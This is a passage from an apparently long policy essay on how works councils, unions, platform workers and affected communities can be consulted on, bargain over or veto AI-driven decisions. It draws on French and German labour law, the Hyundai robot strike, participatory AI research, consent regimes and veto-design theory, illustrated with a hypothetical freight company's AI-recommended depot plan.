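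The France Télévisions case shows how little evidence a council may need to obtain a consultation. About 800 employees had been using MedIAGen since the spring of 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. In its *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris accepted that nobody yet knew precisely how the platform would affect jobs. The judge relied on the company's own presentations, in which it promised greater efficiency and said employees could build assistants to automate everyday tasks. The company had 15 days to open a consultation, after which it would owe €1,500 for each day of delay, for up to six months. The judge also ordered it to suspend the platform's deployment, with a similar penalty if it failed to do so.

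The judge granted only some of the council's requests, refusing to award it €10,000 towards damages or to order the company to hand over a long list of documents, including studies of the effect on employment. The council could ask a court for missing information only once the consultation had begun.

In the two software upgrades, the likely effect on employees mattered more than how new the technology was, which helps explain why councils won some cases and lost others. France Télévisions had replaced the language software behind its chatbot with a large language model, a considerable technical change, but employees still used the chatbot to ask about leave and other personnel matters. In Nanterre, the old skills software already used AI and the new programs did not do much more. However, CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* explains that the company was extending their use from two business units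 to the entire workforce and would use the data in appraisals.

The Copilot ruling is harder to reconcile with the others, because employees could also choose whether to use MedIAGen. One difference is that Copilot's trial had a fixed end and the company had not yet decided whether to adopt it. Another is that the Copilot council relied on a rule about important changes to working conditions, and the judge found no such change. The judge also observed that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health. In the France Télévisions case, the council also relied on the rule about new technology, and the judge held that this rule did not require an important change. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* argues that the Copilot council would have lost under either rule because its fears were hypothetical. That is plausible, but the fears about MedIAGen were not much more specific.

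Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, thinks the MedIAGen ruling went too far. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, he argues that a council should have to substantiate a foreseeable risk before it can demand consultation, especially when employees have used a tool for months. He adds that suspension makes sense only if the company can still change how it uses the tool. Requiring councils to substantiate the risk first would put them in a difficult position, since the employer usually holds the evidence and the council needs the consultation to obtain it. His condition for suspension is a sensible limit on late claims.

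### A French consultation on the depot

A company that closes a workplace in France must consult the council even if its planning software is old, because the same article of the Labour Code also covers measures that affect the size or structure of the workforce, whether a person or software proposed them. For 180 dismissals, a separate procedure gives the council up to three months, and the labour authority must approve the company's support measures for the workers. Keeping the depot open for three months would cost the freight company €750,000, but it could avoid much of this by starting the consultation early.

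The consultation must come before management takes a decision firm enough to affect the company. For an AI-recommended plan, this means after the system has ranked the options and before the executive approves one. The council could then learn that Plan D, which keeps the depot, costs €3 million a year more than Plan A, or about €16,700 per job. It could ask the company to run the planner again with half the jobs kept, or with the closure spread over three years. The consultation delays the decision, and the employer must explain what it has done with the council's opinion.

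These rules would also constrain AI agents that carry out a plan. In *Junk v Kühnel* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that an employer may not give notice of collective dismissals until it has finished consulting the workers' representatives. If agents sent 180 dismissal notices on the afternoon the executive approved Plan A, the company would be in breach.

The penalty for ignoring a judge may still be too low. Plan A saves the freight company about €13,700 a day compared with its present network. If a court imposed only the €1,500 a day that France Télévisions faced, the company would save money by disobeying. Judges can set a higher penalty, and a council that knows the planner's estimate of the savings can tell the judge how high it needs to be.

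### Platform workers

Delivery riders and drivers who get their work through an app may have no manager to complain to, because software assigns their jobs and can block their accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires that a human take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons, and if the worker asks for a human review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

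CMS notes that the directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, and again before they substantially change how they use those systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems' decisions affect people, with the representatives taking part.

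The right to human review extends to self-employed people, but the right to consultation belongs to employees' representatives, so a worker's legal status matters. The directive therefore requires countries to presume that a person is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put these rules into national law. A rider generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the rights depend on what each parliament has passed. If a country has missed the deadline, its judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. Some national rights are older than the directive. Since 2021, Spain has required all companies with works councils to tell those councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working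 conditions, recruitment or dismissal.

Human review can correct a mistaken block on one driver's account, but it would do little for drivers if the platform left their city because an AI system ranked it least profitable.

### Codetermination in Germany

German works councils, unlike French ones, have a right of codetermination, which means that on certain matters the employer may act only with the council's agreement or a decision that replaces it. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act applies this rule to the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. Most workplace software that records who did what and when therefore needs the council's agreement.

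If the two sides cannot agree, either may take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose an impartial chair together or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The committee's decision binds both sides, although they can ask a court to check whether it stayed within its discretion. Until there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the software.

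The council can therefore delay a system for months and bargain over its terms, but it has no permanent veto. The committee might, for example, allow a freight company to record each lorry's position but forbid it to use the records to discipline drivers. The employer has another reason to settle because it pays for the committee.

A January 2024 case at the Hamburg Labour Court shows a limit of the right. A company had allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools and had issued guidelines for their use. Its group works council asked the court to order the company to block ChatGPT, and the court refused. The employees used ChatGPT in their web browsers through private accounts they paid for themselves, and the company could not see what they did there. The court therefore held that ChatGPT gave the company no means of monitoring them, and an existing agreement covered the browser data.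 It treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which do not require the council's consent. The result might well have been different if the company had supplied the accounts and could have looked at the usage records.

Agreements with a works council can also help individual employees by setting clear limits that they can rely on in court. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to a man whose employer had tested the personnel software Workday with his real data, because the employer had sent its parent company more information about him than its agreement with the works council allowed.

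Parliament strengthened councils' position on AI in 2021. A council that has to assess an AI system may now call in an expert without first proving that it needs one. Employers also need the council's consent to guidelines for choosing whom to recruit, transfer or dismiss, even if AI helped to draw them up.

Codetermination gives a German works council much less power over Plan A's closure of the depot, with the loss of 180 jobs, than over a tracking device in a lorry. A company with more than 20 employees must inform its works council about a closure and try to agree with it on whether, when and how to proceed. If they fail to agree, the company may close the depot anyway, but the council can use the conciliation committee to force it to pay for a social plan, which usually includes severance pay. Regional labour courts disagree about whether a council can stop a closure while the talks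 continue.

The council also has a say over the lorries' timetable, because employers need its agreement on when daily work starts and ends. If the company employed its own drivers, the council could refuse to agree to the night shifts that Plan A requires, and the conciliation committee would have to decide. This is a stronger position than the residents have under any of the laws on noise or environmental studies.

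### The dispute over robots at Hyundai

Workers without codetermination may try to win a similar power by bargaining. In January 2026 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and at other plants later. The company's South Korean union told its members that not one of the robots would enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), a Reuters report. The dispute was about a plan to use AI, whether or not an AI system had recommended it, but the consent requirement the union sought could also apply to AI-recommended plans.

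In June the union voted to authorise a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gives the result as 92% of 39,668 members, while Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, puts it at more than 86% of roughly 40,000. The two figures are consistent if 92% was the share of votes cast rather than of all members. Lee also reports that the union's formal demands included guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI, as well as higher pay and bonuses.

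In the first stoppages, from July 13 to 15, each shift finished two hours early. By the end of July, union members had struck for 30 hours and refused to work on four Saturdays, reducing production by an estimated 42,510 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor workers to stage 4-day partial strikes amid wage dispute* (2026).

Robots could reduce workers' incomes without replacing anyone. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026) explains that the union feared robots would cut overtime and working hours, on which part of its members' pay depended. The union therefore wanted fixed monthly salaries for some members. It did not seek a permanent ban, and Pearl's *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (2026) suggests that it had already accepted the robots' arrival and was bargaining over how to reduce the harm to its members.

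Hyundai denied that robots were part of the dispute, saying that the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and the retirement age (Ars Technica, *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026). A Russian report by Darth Sahara, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026), adds that Hyundai promised to discuss any wider use of the robots with workers' representatives. Money was clearly a large part of the dispute, and headlines about a strike against robots were exaggerated. But the company's denial is hard to reconcile with the demand that Lee describes, or with the settlement, which addressed new technology.

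On August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years, and four days later the two sides reached a deal. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), another Reuters report, sets out the main terms:

- a 4.1% rise in base pay and a bonus of 400% of base pay, with further payments on top
- a higher retirement age once the law changes
- 500 new technical workers by 2028
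- discussions about employment when the company rolls out new businesses

Hyundai also agreed to share information openly about new projects (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). Union members approved the deal on August 31 with 61.55% of the 31,166 votes cast (헤럴드경제 미주판, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결*, 2026).

The union had demanded a veto and obtained something closer to consultation. It had considerable bargaining power, since the strikes lost Hyundai an estimated 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. It may have preferred to use that power to bargain for pay, because no robots were due in its own plants yet. But waiting to bargain over robots is risky, because the union's power depends on the plants needing workers, and each job that a robot can do makes the next strike less costly for Hyundai.

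Some unions have won a right to agree. The 2018–2024 contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts banned fully automated terminals and let employers introduce partly automated equipment only after both sides had agreed on staffing and workforce protections. Such a clause resembles codetermination, but it expires with the contract, so the union must win it again in each negotiation.

### Contractors and workplaces without representatives

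All these powers depend on who counts as the company's workforce. If subcontractors employ the drivers of the 400 nightly lorries in Plan A, the freight company's works council may have no right to negotiate the drivers' hours. A subcontractor can consult its drivers, but it did not write the plan and may lose the contract if it objects. A South Korean law that took effect in March 2026 addresses this problem by letting subcontractors' employees bargain with another company if it has real control over their working conditions. Darth Sahara notes that business decisions that substantially change working conditions can also be subject to collective bargaining.

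Many workers have no representatives. French law does not require consultation on new technology in companies with fewer than 50 employees. In Germany, employees must take the initiative to elect a works council, and fewer than a tenth of eligible workplaces have one. These tend to be larger workplaces, so councils represent roughly two in five employees. In the United States, about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Workers at large American companies generally have a right to 60 days' notice of a plant closure. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that even an employer with a unionized workforce need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business purely for economic reasons. It must bargain only over the effects, such as severance pay.

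An AI planning system could make these gaps more damaging. Suppose the freight company could save the same amount by closing either of two depots, but only one has workers entitled to three months of consultation. If the company enters the cost of that delay in the planner, closing the other depot is €750,000 cheaper in the first year, and the system ranks it first. This could happen without anyone intending to target the workers with the fewest rights. A union's reach is similarly limited. Whatever Hyundai's reasons for starting in Georgia, the Korean union does not bargain for the workers there.

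### When workers and residents want different things

Workers' representatives have no mandate to protect the neighbours. Plan D would save the depot but still send 400 lorries a night through the district, so a works council that persuaded the company to switch from A to D would have done its job without helping any residents. Drivers may prefer the night route if their contract pays extra for night work. They might then see the cost of Plan B's motorway detour as money the company could have spent on wages.

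The law connects workers and residents in only a few ways. French law directs works councils to consider the environmental consequences of the employer's decisions, so the council could raise the noise or the effect on the river during a consultation. It could also show the residents' association how the plans compare, unless the company has lawfully marked the documents as confidential. A German conciliation committee, by contrast, must weigh the interests of the business and the affected employees. If the council refuses the night shifts, the committee can settle the dispute with longer breaks and a free taxi home, and the residents have no seat on the committee from which to object.

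Bargaining power also affects who gets the money. Plan B would cost the company €900,000 a year, and for the same amount it could pay each of the 180 depot workers €5,000 a year. If the workers can hold up the plan and the residents cannot, the company has good reason to pay the workers and keep the night route.

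## Consent and refusal by affected communities

A works council can refuse the night shifts on the drivers' behalf, but the 12,000 residents along the route have no comparable body. Requiring the residents' consent would give them similar power. Some laws already let a community, a city council or a state refuse a project, though somebody else can usually override the refusal.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

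Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight ways officials involve the public. She had advised the US government on a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call all eight "participation".

| Rung | What it could mean for the residents |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | The company puts a few residents on a committee whose real purpose is to promote Plan A |
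| 2. Therapy | The company offers them a course on sleeping through noise |
| 3. Informing | They receive a leaflet with the route and the start date |
| 4. Consultation | The company surveys them and then decides |
| 5. Placation | Two residents join a committee whose advice the company may ignore |
| 6. Partnership | A joint committee settles the route, and neither side can change it alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the committee's seats, or a veto |
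| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the district's roads themselves |

Arnstein called the lowest two rungs of her ladder of participation nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The important boundary is between placation and partnership, because officials keep the right to decide on every rung below it. Public comment on environmental studies and consultation of French works councils fall below this boundary, while German codetermination falls above it. Arnstein argued that participation without power lets officials say they considered every side even when only some sides benefit.

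Arnstein admitted that her ladder of citizen participation was a simplification, and listed objections to citizen control, including higher costs and fragmented public services. The ladder ranks only how much power people have, so it gives no assurance that residents would use a veto fairly towards people outside their district.

### What participatory AI projects let people decide

Researchers still use the ladder to judge efforts to involve the public in AI. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They searched computing and AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", and excluded articles that only recommended or criticised participation.

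All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Eight let them give input on the model, such as what it should optimise, and eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Only a handful let participants lead any part of the design, and none let them rule out AI, because each had begun as an AI project. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases. Only 18 articles described meeting the same people more than once, and one researcher told the reviewers that by "participatory" they meant two hours.

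The sample covers published research, so it reveals little about the power people have in city councils or unions. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects, gives a much more favourable picture, classing 39 as community-led and only 6 as public consultation. But it includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such influence is. Even among these projects, just nine involved people in developing the model.

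A community's influence may also end when the system goes into use. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that most current practice only informs or consults people and warns that control usually returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Its author is helping to build a crisis-reporting system in Malawi in which community councils are meant to oversee later updates, and calls the work an early experiment. The travel, translation and payments for participants cost more than AI development budgets typically allow.

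*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that participation lacks legal "teeth" and that people need the option of refusing a system altogether. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had objected that participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions, and that AI rarely coerces anyone in new ways. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI. That is debatable for a chatbot, but the residents clearly cannot opt out of 400 lorries a night.

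### Objections that Allegheny County's records left out

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a risk score to families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners have used the score since August 2016 to help decide whether to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) uses 22 documents from Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland to examine what happened to objections to the tool's basic premise.

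In its published answers to common questions, the county describes community engagement as a priority throughout the project and says it held six meetings on it, including three early ones to collect feedback. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would gather or share new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The county also commissioned an outside ethics review, which found the tool appropriate, and later commissioned evaluations of how it worked.

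Pandey and Saxena point out that the outside stakeholders named in the county's documents were mainly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents shows affected families taking part or records the objection that the tool treats poverty as evidence of danger to a child. Researchers had heard this objection from affected families in a study published in 2019, and two of those researchers had helped to build the tool. The ethics review concentrated on whether the predictions were accurate, and a 2024 evaluation also examined racial disparities, but neither addressed whether a county should use signs of poverty to score parents at all.

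Pandey and Saxena call this filtering the legibility trap. An agency decides in advance which kinds of input it will record, then uses those records to account for its conduct. A comment about data security fits those categories, but a demand to abandon the system does not. The same would happen if the freight company asked residents which streets they would prefer for the night route without letting them answer "none".

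The study analyses documents, so it cannot show what officials heard or privately considered. It also relies on two researchers who work on this subject to judge whether an objection is "missing". But anyone can check their narrower claim that the published record omits the families' main objection. They recommend that agencies include demands not to deploy a system in the dissent they publish, which would take few resources and make the omission harder to repeat.

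### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the best-developed claim to refuse a project. Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their consent before approving a project that affects their land or resources. The consent must be free of pressure and based on adequate information about the project's effects. The Declaration is not legally binding, and many governments interpret Article 32 as requiring them to seek consent in good faith but not necessarily to obtain it.

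A 1976 federal law on Aboriginal land in Australia's Northern Territory goes further. Mineral exploration there requires the following steps:

1. The company gets the territory government's permission to negotiate and applies to the land council, a public body that represents the land's traditional owners.
2. The land council identifies the owners and arranges meetings at which the company explains its proposal.
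3. The owners decide as a group, following their traditional decision process if they have one.
4. If they consent, the land council and the company agree on terms. If they refuse, the company generally cannot apply again for five years.

The federal government can override the owners' refusal by proclaiming that the national interest requires the exploration. Since 1987, owners who consent to exploration have also been unable to refuse a later mine, although nobody knows at that stage how large it will be. Residents who approved an AI planning system before seeing any of its plans would accept a similar risk.

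Canada leaves more of the decision to judges. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), its Supreme Court held that a government needs the consent of Indigenous people who hold title to land before letting others use it. Without consent, the government must convince a court that a compelling public purpose justifies the project.

No international body records how often communities refuse projects or what happens afterwards, so there is no reliable success rate. Any count would also miss cases in which a company hears of opposition and never applies. Refusal clearly succeeded in the Niyamgiri hills in eastern India, where the company Vedanta planned to obtain bauxite from land sacred to the Dongria Kondh people. In 2013 India's Supreme Court referred the dispute to village assemblies. All 12 that voted rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January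 2014. The villagers succeeded because the court gave their vote legal weight and the ministry respected it.

### Council votes on police surveillance

In some American cities, the police must get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena count 25 US jurisdictions that had passed such laws by 2021. The civil liberties groups that promote these laws call the model Community Control Over Police Surveillance.

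In Oakland, California, the police must write a policy for using a surveillance technology and a report on its likely effects before the city council can approve it. The nine volunteers on the Privacy Advisory Commission review both documents in public and make a recommendation. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected. The police must then report on its use every year. These steps require the police to justify the technology, whereas critics in Allegheny County had to persuade a county that had already chosen its tool.

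Residents have no veto, because the commission only advises the council. In December 2025 the council approved a contract for licence-plate cameras from the company Flock after the commission had declined to support it. The commission also depends on the police for information. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents the commission requested, and the commission's volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

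Police can also bypass the vote in some emergencies. Detroit passed its ordinance in 2021, after years of protest against a facial recognition contract that the police had signed without council approval. The ordinance lets the police skip the vote in "exigent circumstances". Tawana Petty, an organiser who had campaigned against facial recognition, objected that the police would define the term themselves and that the council would approve extensions behind closed doors. Voters can also loosen the rules. In March 2024 San Franciscans approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before proposing a policy for it.

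There is no national count of refusals. Councils have approved many requests, often with conditions. Some cities, including Oakland, have banned police use of facial recognition entirely.

### Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave US states a formal veto over a permanent store for nuclear waste but let Congress override it. Once the president recommended a site, the state had 60 days to submit a notice of disapproval. The notice blocked the project unless both houses of Congress voted to approve the site within 90 days of continuous session. A simple majority was enough, and special rules prevented opponents from delaying the vote indefinitely.

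President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as a nuclear waste site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override the veto in May. The Senate followed in July, after a deciding vote of 60 to 39, and Bush signed the resolution the same month. No state has used the veto at any other time. The result was easy to predict, since members from the other 49 states had reason to prefer that the waste go to Nevada.

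Yet Yucca Mountain has never received any waste. Nevada fought the project in court and refused it permanent water rights. Its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007, and the Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010, after which Congress stopped funding it. Nevada's political influence stopped the project after its formal veto had failed. A district with 12,000 residents would be unlikely to have that much influence.

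The failure left other communities with spent fuel at dozens of sites around the country, and the federal government has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it. But a right to refuse that cannot be overridden does not always lead to deadlock. Canada's nuclear waste organisation promised to build only where the hosts were willing, and in 2024 it chose a site in Ontario after both the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to continue with the process.

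### Proposals for consent over AI

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by AI should be entitled to help govern it. This "power right" is broader than a right to an explanation or a correction, because it covers a system's goals, data and acceptable risks. The paper adapts Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation into four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. Companies control the system in the second tier and governments in the third, with some public input in both. In the highest, citizens have considerable authority, for example through assemblies that oversee deployment or trusts that own the training data.

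Mushkani and colleagues would start with advisory local AI councils, which might later gain decision-making power. They draw on nine existing projects but acknowledge that many such efforts share knowledge more than power. They note the objections that citizens may lack expertise and favour local interests, and answer that experts could handle technical matters while communities set the goals. That division would suit Plan A, where residents could set a limit on night lorries and experts could run the solver.

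*The urban right to AI* (2026) treats audit rights and pause triggers as basic parts of a participatory system, because powerful interests can capture participation that has no enforceable authority. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) develops this into a procedure for cities, based on two projects with Montréal residents, one that rated streets from photographs and one that generated images of possible public spaces. It divides a system's life into five stages, each with a decision gate where officials need fresh authorisation to continue.

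| Decision gate | Examples of what would trigger a pause |
|---|---|
| Before design | A single score hides a dispute over values |
| Before building or buying the system | Residents have no way to seek redress |
| Before a trial | Error rates are unacceptable for certain groups or areas |
| Before wider use | The city exceeds the approved purpose, or complaints form a pattern |
| Before renewal | The system's behaviour has drifted, or the city has broken the rules |

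Standing groups of residents, called deliberative cells, could recommend a pause, while a committee of the city council would authorise important uses and changes. This puts the residents near placation on Arnstein's ladder. The image project shows why a pause might be justified. Researchers had adjusted the image generator to match residents' preferences, but in 52.4% of 2,100 later comparisons, residents chose neither the adjusted version nor the original. A city that presented the adjusted images as what residents wanted would overstate the evidence.

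*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger to keep an agency from forgetting what people told it. This digital record links each contribution to the change it caused and to a test that anyone can repeat after an update. If residents complained that a planner ignored sleeping hours, for instance, the operator would record the complaint, add a limit on night traffic and check every new version against it. If a version failed, a community representative with a "capability voucher" could pause that function until the operator fixed it. Contributors whose tests remained useful would also earn credits, which the operator could convert into payment.

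The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, so it would not bind an unwilling freight company. The proposal reports no long-term use of the ledger. Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one specified how it paid participants. None fully explained what participants had consented to or what their contributions had changed.

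*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards a real veto. It proposes a committee that could block the transfer or deployment of AI research for military use, while leaving scientists free to investigate and publish. People from affected communities would have the same voting power as technical experts. Predefined triggers would limit the veto to cases such as credible military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. The committee would decide collectively, its decisions would be open to appeal, and its members would be protected from retaliation.

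Sahoo and colleagues base their formal argument for this proposal on a toy model. With six organisations in a chain and the model's default settings, only about 13% of responsibility is enforceable. The model then assumes that a veto raises this to 100%, so it assumes its own conclusion. Sahoo and colleagues have not studied how AI vetoes work in practice, and they call for research on real veto decisions.

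Their historical comparisons provide better evidence. Ethics boards at American research institutions must approve most federally funded studies on human subjects before they begin, and can halt them later. This shows that an organisation can operate with a binding internal veto. But the boards protect the people taking part in a study and have no authority over harm to others, which is the kind the residents would suffer.

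### Whether neighbours may hold a veto

American law may prevent a government from giving a small group of residents the final decision on using an AI system. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that tenants' councils should sometimes be able to veto AI systems that landlords or housing agencies use to screen tenants or allocate repairs. It also examines when such a veto becomes an unlawful transfer of public power to private people.

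In U.S. zoning law, whether a community may block a plan depends partly on who holds the power to refuse. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that allowed a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The Court objected that the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, with no review of their decision. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), however, it upheld a requirement that land-use changes win 55% of the vote in a city referendum, which it treated as a power the people had kept for themselves. Tribal governments have a stronger claim to refuse a plan than tenants' councils do, because they have sovereign authority over their territory.

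A citywide vote on Plan A would therefore be easier to defend legally than a veto for people living on the route, but it would help those residents less, since most voters in a large city would never hear the lorries. Predefined triggers and appeals like those that Sahoo and colleagues propose might make a residents' veto easier to defend. For example, residents could refuse only if forecast noise exceeded a set limit, and a court could check the forecast.

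### Local fights over data centres

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are now the largest test of whether communities can refuse AI infrastructure. Developers usually need a local government to rezone land or grant a permit, so a council can often stop a project at a given site by voting no. Residents object to the noise, the demand for water and electricity, and the loss of farmland.

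Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that another $98 billion was blocked or delayed in the following three months. These figures are developers' planned spending, and delayed projects may still go ahead, so they do not measure economic losses.

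In January 2026 the energy news site Heatmap reported that developers had cancelled at least 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Residents were contesting 99 of roughly 770 planned data centres. Heatmap estimated that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. That rate is far higher than the results of environmental lawsuits would suggest, but residents may choose to fight the projects that look weakest, and developers can withdraw for several reasons at once, such as local opposition and a shortage of power.

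A local refusal may not be final. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a huge data centre. The developer and landowners sued within days. The township settled and let the project proceed, largely because it could not easily afford a long case. In return, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

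Tucson, Arizona, had more success in changing a project than in stopping it. In August 2025 its council unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre and supply it with city water. The developer continued outside the city limits with a new air-cooled design, which uses much less water but generally more electricity.

State governments can override a local decision to accept or refuse a project. By February 2026, legislators in at least six states, including New York, had proposed a temporary statewide halt to new data centres. Pandey and Saxena note that some places have strengthened public input while others have moved to take decisions away from local government. A statewide halt would protect towns that lack the money to resist, but it would also apply to towns that want the tax revenue.

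The main objection to local vetoes is that they shift burdens onto others. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise, but people elsewhere bear most of the loss from scarcer or more expensive computing. The developer may also move to a poorer place with fewer lawyers. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the region, though residents of the next town had no say in Caledonia's decision.

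A town's approval of a data centre, like its refusal, can burden people elsewhere. The town collects property tax, while everyone on the regional grid may pay for the extra demand. The independent monitor of PJM, the electricity market serving 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of costs in one auction for generating capacity to current and expected data centres. The town's approval does not mean that those customers have consented. The burden on outsiders is therefore a reason to limit a town's veto to local effects, such as noise and land use, and leave the grid to a regional regulator. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer decide alone.

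The same reasoning applies to the freight company's night route. If the district could veto it, the lorries would move to Plan B's motorway. The company would have to keep its present network if the households there could refuse too.

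## How to divide blocking power among groups

Economists and mathematicians have looked for ways to divide blocking power among groups so that each has some protection but their vetoes can't block every plan.

### What it costs to require more agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, describes the basic trade-off in choosing how many people, *K*, in a group of *N* must agree before it acts. If *K* is small, a few people can adopt plans that hurt the others, and Buchanan and Tullock call this expected harm external costs. As *K* rises, a plan's supporters must win over more of the people it would hurt, so external costs fall and reach zero when everyone must agree. But decision-making costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, rise with *K*. They rise steeply near unanimity because each remaining person knows that the plan depends on them.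 The best *K* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Suppose the freight company had to put its plan to ten delegates and needed *K* of them to agree. The expected harm is €100,000 for each delegate whose agreement is not needed, and bargaining costs €10,000 times the square of *K*. The total is €910,000 if one delegate must agree and €1 million if all ten must. It is lowest, at €750,000, if five must agree. Different figures would give a different threshold. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a simple majority has no special status, and that decisions capable of severe harm need a higher threshold than routine ones.

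They assumed that people choose the threshold before they know which side of later decisions they will be on. The company's neighbours already know, so they would ask for unanimity and the company would ask for *K* = 1. Unanimity among all 12,000 residents is practically impossible anyway. Even if each resident independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agreed would be about 1 in 160,000.

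Giving vetoes to a few organised groups can also block a plan that might have benefited everybody. Suppose the residents, the depot workers and the downstream state each hold one. Each group could demand nearly what it would cost the company to do without its consent: €0.9 million a year for the residents, €3 million for the workers and €1.4 million for the state. These demands add up to €5.3 million, but Plan A saves only €5 million compared with the present network, so the company drops the plan and no one receives anything.

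The legal scholar Michael Heller named this pattern the tragedy of the anticommons in 1998. When many people can each forbid the use of something, it may go unused even though they could all gain by sharing the proceeds. Heller's example was Moscow after the fall of communism, where several agencies and owners could each obstruct the lease of a shop. Shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. The comparison with Plan A holds only if the company could have compensated every group for its losses. If it couldn't, keeping the present network is the better outcome.

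### Moulin's proportional veto core

In 1978, the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure that gives everyone a veto without causing a deadlock. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) explain in *Computing the proportional veto core*, each participant proposes one option, and the list also includes the status quo. The participants then take turns striking out the option they like least, which leaves one option that is nobody's worst. However, the result can depend on who goes first, and the procedure works only if there is exactly one more option than there are participants.

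In 1981 Hervé Moulin, another economist, extended the idea to groups of any size and lists of any length. Roughly, 30% of the voters can strike out up to 30% of the options. Suppose there are *n* voters and *m* options. A group *T* blocks an option *x* if there is a set of options *S* such that everyone in *T* prefers every option in *S* to *x*, and

*|T|/n > 1 − |S|/m*

A group blocks an option *x* if its share of the voters is larger than the share of options it would have to strike out to leave only options it prefers to *x*. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group blocks.

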